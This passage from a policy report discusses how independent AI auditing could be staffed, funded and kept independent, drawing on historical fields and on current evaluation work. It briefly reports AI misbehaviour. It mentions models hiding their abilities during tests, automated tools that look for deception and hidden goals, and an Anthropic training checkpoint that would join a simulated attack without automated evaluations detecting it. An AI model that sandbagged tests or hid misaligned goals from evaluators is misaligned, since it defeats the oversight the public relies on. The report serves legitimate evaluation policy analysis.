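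Political suspicion of other evaluators may also help these firms. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism. An executive who wants to avoid a quarrel with the White House could choose Ernst & Young because it is unlikely to be called an activist group.

The commercial firms' main weakness is that few of their staff know how to test a frontier model. Ordinary audit work includes checking that a manager approved a release, but not finding out whether a model hides its abilities during a test. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different expertise, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system.

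They would also struggle to meet the independence conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which rules out other significant business with the audited company. Ernst & Young has audited the accounts of both Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta for many years. American law lets a company's financial auditor take on some related examinations if the board's audit committee agrees, so Ernst & Young might be allowed to audit those companies' AI, but a strict reading of the letter would exclude it. Applying the same condition to all the large accounting and consulting firms would leave few candidates with enough staff.

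It therefore seems most likely that the work will be divided. An accounting or security firm would hold the contract, interview managers and check records, and would pay a specialist group to test the models. This would give small evaluators an income, and they would need far fewer people than if they did the whole audit. But the firm would decide what to ask the specialists and how much of their answer to include, so it could reduce a warning to a footnote before the board saw it. Specialists could protect themselves by insisting on a right to publish, although a firm that wants to avoid trouble with its client might then choose another specialist.

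Donor-funded evaluators will probably lose much of the routine work. That needn't be a failure. If Schellman can check access logs well at a profit, a foundation has no reason to pay METR to do it. The danger is that companies will treat the routine audit as sufficient and stop giving access to the groups that ask harder questions.

### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to stop AI companies from choosing lenient auditors. The clearinghouse would supervise audit firms, accredit those that meet minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies, and assign auditors to companies. The fees would also help new audit firms get started.

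As in the Gujarat experiment, a company couldn't punish its auditor for an unwelcome report. Two small evaluators could also survive a dispute with Google, which neither could if Google provided most of its income. METR would have to decide whether money from the pool counts as money from AI companies. It could reasonably accept the money, since its rule is meant to prevent a company from rewarding or punishing it.

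In their memo, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh prefer supervised private auditors to a federal testing agency because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence and expertise and exposed them to more partisan influence. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, so an administration that wanted to protect a favoured company could change the accreditation rules or put a friendly official in charge of assignments. The Securities and Exchange Commission replaced almost the whole board of the PCAOB even though the PCAOB had separate income. Garcia and Siegel Singh's plan would put some distance between politicians and each audit, but it wouldn't make the system independent of the government.

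The voluntary fees are a bigger weakness. Suppose that six companies each pay $3 million a year into the pool, and one leaves after an auditor reports that its safeguards don't work. The auditor may keep its income, but the clearinghouse loses a sixth of its $18 million budget and will know that the report was the reason. The financial pressure that used to fall on the auditor would now fall on the body that assigns auditors. Companies that expect bad results may also never join. A compulsory levy, like the one on listed companies that pays for the PCAOB, would solve this, but it would be harder to get through Congress.

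AI companies would also object, because they might have to show their most valuable secrets to a firm they didn't choose and don't trust, and whose staff might later join a competitor. Accreditation could include security checks, and companies could be allowed to reject an auditor for a stated conflict of interest. The right to reject would need that limit, because a company that could turn down auditors for any reason would soon be choosing its own again.

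Assignment also works poorly when there are few auditors. Gujarat had plenty of firms that could take a pollution sample, but if only two groups can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, a lottery between them changes little, and adding unqualified groups would make the audits worse. The profession would therefore have to grow before the clearinghouse could work as intended, although the clearinghouse's fees might help it grow.

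### Could audits do more harm than good?

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, supports outside assessment but warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect most people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The accord already shows how a system could neglect widespread harms. The controls that the companies agreed to in December concern models that gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways, so even an excellent audit of those controls would not show parents whether a chatbot is safe for a lonely 14-year-old.

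The third warning is most relevant to proposals for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would certify that AI models meet particular requirements. Some supporters want certified companies to get partial protection from lawsuits. This protection would create strong demand for certification, because avoiding one $50 million judgment would be worth far more than any audit fee. It would also make a lenient certifier very valuable to its clients. People harmed by a certified model might then find it harder to win compensation than if nobody had inspected it.

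The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Accreditation can't fix this, because an accredited auditor who uses a poor test will still get a poor answer, and the accreditation may lead others to trust that answer too much.

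Waiting for good tests before auditing AI companies would leave the public relying on the companies' own claims, which come from equally poor tests, and the companies have a stronger motive than auditors to report good results. Financial auditing also improved partly through failure, as after the McKesson & Robbins fraud. Learning this way is less acceptable in AI, because an AI company's first disastrous failure could be much worse than an accounting fraud. But it is hard to see how auditors would get better tests without companies to practise on.

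The Center lists eight factors it thinks effective assessment will need. No legislature is likely to get all eight right the first time, and opponents of audits could use such a list to justify doing nothing. But lawmakers can act now on the Center's warning about legal protection. They could start with the narrow audits that are already possible, provided that passing one doesn't shield a company from lawsuits over harms the auditor never examined.

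## Which conditions carry over from the historical cases to AI evaluators

Every historical field that gained lasting influence had someone besides its donors who needed its work, and most had trained people ready when that need arose. Donors can train AI evaluators fairly easily, but they will find it harder to create a need for the evaluators' work.

The table puts the cases side by side. The sums aren't adjusted for inflation, and several cover only part of what donors gave.

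| Field | Donor money and years | Trained people | Clients | Legitimacy | After the donors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | $10–20 million, late 1960s–1970s | Scholars and students at two centers | Congress, courts, medical schools, hospitals | From lawmakers and judges, despite doctors | Universities and hospitals | Lasted and changed hospitals |
| Cryonics, molecular nanotechnology | Total unknown, since the 1960s and 1980s | Few scientists would join | Very few | Neighbouring scientists refused it | No replacement | Survived but stayed tiny |
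| Law and economics | At least $4.45 million in 1985–89, more before and after | Fellows, professors, judges | Law schools | From elite law schools | Law schools pay professors | Lasted and probably changed some rulings |
| First conservative law firms | Millions, from 1973 | Weak recruits | Businesses with their own interests | Weak | Many foundations left | Many failed |
| Palliative care | About $45 million from one donor, plus others, from 1994 | Over 80 faculty scholars | Hospitals hoping to save money | Specialty status in 2006 | Hospital salaries, membership fees | In most larger hospitals |
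| Geriatrics | $451 million from one donor by 2012 | 1,164 academics | Patients, but Medicare pays little | Certificate since 1988, low prestige | Uncertain federal grants | Too few specialists, though skills spread |
| Biomedical engineering | Over $700 million, 1975–2006 | 1,500 grants to junior faculty | Universities, agencies, companies | University departments | Universities and a federal institute | Over 100 degree programmes |
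| Conflict resolution | $160 million from one donor, 1984–2004 | Eighteen university centres | Courts and companies, for mediation only | Partial, with no national certificate | No equal donor | Practice spread, shared bodies lost support |
| Forest certification | Over $2.6 million from two donors, 1992–2001, plus others | A few early certifiers | Shops and their suppliers | Broad membership, but rival labels | Fees | About 5% of the world's forest |
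| Company auditing | None | About 15,000 accountants in 1933 | Required by law | Damaged by scandals | Companies pay | Lasted, with persistent faults |

### What the table supports

Every field that lasted and had influence had trained people, but so did geriatrics and conflict resolution. A supply of trained people therefore looks necessary but not sufficient.

Clients explain more of the difference. No field in the table gained lasting influence without them, though having them didn't guarantee good work. Who the clients are and whether they can shop around matters as much as whether they exist. The first conservative law firms let their wealthy backers distort their choice of cases. Timber companies pay for forest certificates but can buy one that is easier to get from another certifier.

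Legitimacy mattered mainly when it came from people who could require or buy the work. Bioethicists did without surgeons' approval because they had the attention of Congress and the courts. Geriatrics declined even though it had an official certificate 18 years before palliative care did. Company auditing survived Enron because the law still required companies to hire auditors.

Exit from donors' money is barely a separate condition, because it mostly depends on having clients. Biomedical engineering had other payers ready when Whitaker closed, but most of Hewlett's grantees did not. Cryonicists have kept going on donors' money for decades, though with little influence.

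### How far to trust ten cases

With only four pairs of fields, a pattern could arise by chance. A condition that has no effect and is equally likely to favour either field in a pair would favour the successful field in all four pairs one time in 16. Someone who checks four such conditions has about a 23% chance of finding at least one that does so. With ten conditions, the chance is almost half.

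The people who chose and described these cases also knew how they ended. That makes it easy to call the Senate's 1968 hearings on medical ethics "client demand". If bioethics had failed, a historian might have called the same hearings a passing reaction to heart transplants.

The conditions also tend to occur together. When a hospital hires a palliative doctor, the job attracts recruits to the field, and their research may persuade another hospital to hire. The cases therefore cover only a few of the 16 possible combinations of the four conditions. No case had eager clients and generous donors but no trained people, for example, so the table can't show how quickly training could catch up.

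It also leaves out funding from small donors. Muehlhauser found that environmental and animal advocacy grew mostly through large networks of such donors. Evaluators might raise some money this way, and losing any one donor would then not hurt them. But it is harder to raise money for reports on how a model behaves under test than for protecting whales.

The comparison is best used as a list of warnings. The randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat is much stronger evidence about how auditors behave, but it tested how auditors are assigned and paid, not how to build a profession.

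### Training people

Fellowships and courses carry over most easily. The shortage they could fill was obvious by March 2024. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), published that month by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, reported complaints that too few people could evaluate AI systems. The people who complained also lacked data, computing power and settled standards, which fellowships don't provide.

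When AI companies hire away trainees, donors pay more for each one who stays independent. Suppose a donor trains 100 people for $10 million, or $100,000 each, and 60 of them join AI companies within three years. The donor has then paid $250,000 for each of the 40 who stay. The other 60 may do useful safety work at the companies, but they no longer add to the supply of independent evaluators. By contrast, Hartford's trainees mostly stayed in geriatrics, though the field failed to attract others.

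Britain's AI Security Institute gives some reason for optimism about recruitment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that it has brought top technical people into government for less than the private sector pays. Part of the attraction is probably the chance to test important models before release. If so, evaluators with good access will find it easier to recruit, and a company that restricts their access may also cause them to lose staff.

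Donors could also fund free, shared tools like Inspect, the institute's testing software. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, so people who learn it in one job can use it in another. Such tools save every new evaluator money, but no single evaluator has much reason to pay for them because the savings are spread across the field.

### Finding clients

A statute or an accord can create demand for frontier audits, as a statute did for company auditors in 1933. But frontier auditors have few potential clients. The White House accord covers only six companies, while a palliative care team that lost one hospital could look for work at thousands of others.

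In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for private "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators, the news site CalMatters reports. Neither law requires audits, but both should help buyers find a competent evaluator. Standards and registries create little work for evaluators unless a customer or another law requires an audit.

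Business demand for AI verification is still thin. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* summarises a panel that found industry demand too weak, largely because few buyers know such services exist, and found venture capitalists reluctant to invest. Fathom campaigns for private verification bodies, so it had an incentive to describe a healthier market. However, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in Britain, checking AI systems of all kinds supports 12,500 jobs and adds over £1 billion a year to the economy. Most of that work has little to do with frontier models, so these figures are a poor guide to how many people METR's kind of auditing could employ.

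Insurers could bring auditors more clients even if no new AI companies appear. Brundage told Kahn that insurers selling business-interruption coverage might demand audits of the models their customers rely on. If 1,000 insured firms depended on one model, charging each $2,000 would raise $2 million, enough for a moderate audit that no single firm would buy. The insurer would have to collect the money, because each firm would prefer to let the others pay. The developer would still have to give the auditors access to the model.

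### Earning trust

Legitimacy will be harder to get than it was for most of the historical fields, because much of the money now available to AI evaluators comes from shares in the companies they examine. John D. Rockefeller III, by contrast, didn't make his money from hospitals. The nearest parallel in the table is the first conservative law firms, though METR has shown more independence than they did by publishing several unwelcome findings about Anthropic. Disclosure like Transluce's helps readers judge the conflict of interest, but a long record of publishing unwelcome findings would reassure them more.

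The science is also unsettled. METR wrote in its November assessment that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. When honest experts can disagree about the same data, it is easy for a company to dismiss an evaluator's criticism as bias, or for a sceptic to attribute its reassurance to friendship with the company. Donors can help by paying for research on measurement, which is slower and less visible than another round of tests.

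Evaluators need enough approval from lawmakers, judges, insurers and large customers, who can make a company act on their findings. They don't need everyone's approval, and neither did bioethicists. Support from both political parties is therefore more valuable to them than praise from other AI safety researchers.

### Replacing the donors' money

Biomedical engineers could move into university departments, where tuition fees helped pay their salaries. AI evaluators have no obvious equivalent. Universities can teach evaluation and employ some of the researchers, but a professor with classes to teach can't spend every day inside a company for several years. That leaves evaluators with four main sources of income.

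| Income | Who can cut it off | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the audited company | The company | Worst, especially with few clients |
| Pooled levy | Companies if it is voluntary, lawmakers if it is compulsory | Good if a neutral body assigns the work |
| Government contract | Officials and their political superiors | Protects against companies but not politicians |
| Endowment | Nobody, once the donor has given it | Best, but nobody can easily punish poor work |

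Fees paid by developers are the quickest funding to arrange, but they create the conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial exposed. A levy is better, and some companies say they accept the idea. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic's policy framework calls for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping around for an auditor.

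Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* sketches how a pooled fund might work. An independent non-profit would run it, partly because competitors who pool money can face antitrust problems. The fund would pay only assessors with good security and a record of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The article cites the AI Safety Fund as a precedent. The Meridian Institute, which first ran that fund, has since closed, so the organization managing a pool needs secure funding too.

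Government contracts could support a larger and more permanent body. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department. Such centres are private organisations with a long-term government sponsor, so they can hire more freely than an agency can. They are meant to give objective advice, but an organisation with only one sponsor will be reluctant to embarrass it.

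An endowment would be expensive, but people with new AI fortunes could afford one. Continuous audits of all six companies might cost $24 million a year. An endowment that paid out 4% a year would need $600 million to fund them forever, somewhat less than Whitaker spent on biomedical engineering. A fund that earned 4% and only had to last ten years would need about $195 million. The trustees should invest the money outside AI, so that a damaging report couldn't shrink the evaluator's savings.

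The ten-year version seems better because it would give lawmakers time to create a compulsory levy, and because nobody knows what evaluators should be doing in 2050. If the levy never came, though, the field would face the same sudden loss of funding that Hewlett's grantees did, but with more time to prepare.

### Decades against months

In bioethics, about two decades passed between the founding of the Hastings Center and the accreditation rule on hospital ethics committees. AI evaluators are trying to build a profession around a technology that changes much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half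 the time.

A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase every year. The best public models can now complete tasks of up to about 27 hours. If the trend continued until the start of 2028, the year of Illinois's first compulsory audits, they would manage tasks of about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks. Audit rules designed in late 2026 would have been designed for very different systems.

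Tests become too easy for new models at the same pace. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). In March 2025, the best models could do tasks that take people about an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that by January 2026, even an enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do.

Replacing worn-out tests gets steadily more expensive because the new ones need longer tasks. METR pays people to do each task to find out how long it takes. At $100 an hour, one attempt at an eight-hour task costs $800 and one at a 350-hour task costs $35,000, and several people need to try each task. A donor who gives an evaluator the same budget every year is therefore paying for less testing each year.

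METR's time horizon trend is fairly solid, but the exact lengths of the horizons are not. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He couldn't rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to better workers, which might bias the doubling time.

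A more serious objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times the length observed at OpenAI and 41 times the length observed at Google. Naam is right that nobody should read the chart as a forecast of what AI can do in an office. But even if real abilities doubled only once a year, they would grow about a thousandfold in the ten years a field might take to set up its journals and degrees.

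Some of the historical methods suit AI poorly because it changes so quickly. A five-year certificate like those for forests would be worthless for a model that its developer replaces in months. Doctoral programmes are still useful for research on measurement, but short conversion courses for security specialists and financial auditors would help sooner. A scandal in AI could produce a law as quickly as the Enron scandal did, so donors have a strong reason to get some people and standards ready beforehand.

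### When AI does the evaluating

AI may also change how many people the field needs. *ANCHOR* (2026) reviews several systems that automate parts of the work. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 before release with one of them, in which AI agents look for deception and hidden goals. In another, Petri, one model invents a situation, talks to the tested model over many turns, and fakes the results of any tools it uses, to see whether it misbehaves. Software can run thousands of such tests in the day it might take a person to write and run a few.

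The savings depend on how much of the job can be automated. Suppose an audit team has 50 people, 70% of their work can be automated, and one person using AI can do as much of that work as ten could before. The team would need 15 people for the rest and three or four for the automated part, or about 19 in all. If cheaper testing then led companies or regulators to ask for three times as much of both kinds of work, the team would grow to about 56. Automation might not shrink the profession, though it would shift jobs towards interviewing, deciding what to test and judging what the results mean.

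So far AI seems weakest at those parts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its own researchers rated none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Given the pace of progress, these results could be out of date within a year, so a donor shouldn't plan a decade of training around them.

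Automated tests can also understate risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a version of an Anthropic model, saved during training, that was strongly inclined to join in a simulated copy of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated evaluations did not detect that it was severely misaligned. ANCHOR reports that a test may also find little harm because the AI playing the attacker refuses to behave badly enough.

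Independence is a further problem, because the best AI tools for evaluators come from the companies under evaluation. An auditor who uses Claude to examine Claude may miss faults that both copies share, and Anthropic could withdraw access. Using a rival's model would expose one company's secrets to another company's software. An evaluator could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. The AI Security Institute found that, on cyber tasks, recent open models match closed models released four to seven months earlier. That lag is tolerable for reading logs but a bigger problem for detecting deception by a more capable model.

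Donors who expect evaluation to be automated should still fund human evaluators now. Somebody has to check the automated evaluators against careful human work, and that is much easier while people can still do the work themselves.

### Should governments do the testing instead?

Government testing would avoid most of the money problem, because taxpayers would fund it and evaluators would need neither company fees nor gifts from people with AI shares. Officials can handle secrets about weapons that a charity shouldn't have, and a legislature can give them a right of entry, which donors can't. The AI Security Institute shows that a state body can also be good at the job. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of weaknesses in models before release, and ten other countries have set up similar organisations.

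The institute has no legal right of entry yet, so AI companies can withhold models from it. In September 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted new models kept from Britain until it was sure American systems were secure. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic hadn't submitted a model. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the White House changed its mind in October, and access returned after 17 days. If testers normally get a month with a model before release, that delay would use up more than half of it.

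America's own testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, is supposed to be independent, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models, but it hadn't released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). When a government tester publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting the public.

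Public bodies can come to rely on AI companies too. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory. METR has stricter rules against taking company money.

Legislation could fix some of this. In June, a House committee approved a bill to put the American centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make the centre harder to defund or abolish, but not necessarily to silence. A British law could require companies to share their models before selling them in Britain.

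On balance, governments should do the tests that need state secrets or legal force, but they shouldn't be the only testers. If there are private evaluators too, some evaluation work can continue when a government centre stops publishing or a charity loses its grants. Both kinds of evaluator would still fail if AI companies refused them access, so a legal right of access would help private evaluators as much as public ones.

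Governments can also help build the profession. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the AI Security Institute to help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation body to certify the firms that meet them. Public agencies would then hire from among the certified firms. A power company or hospital trust that needs such checks every year would give evaluators a client that isn't an AI company, which donors have so far been unable to provide.
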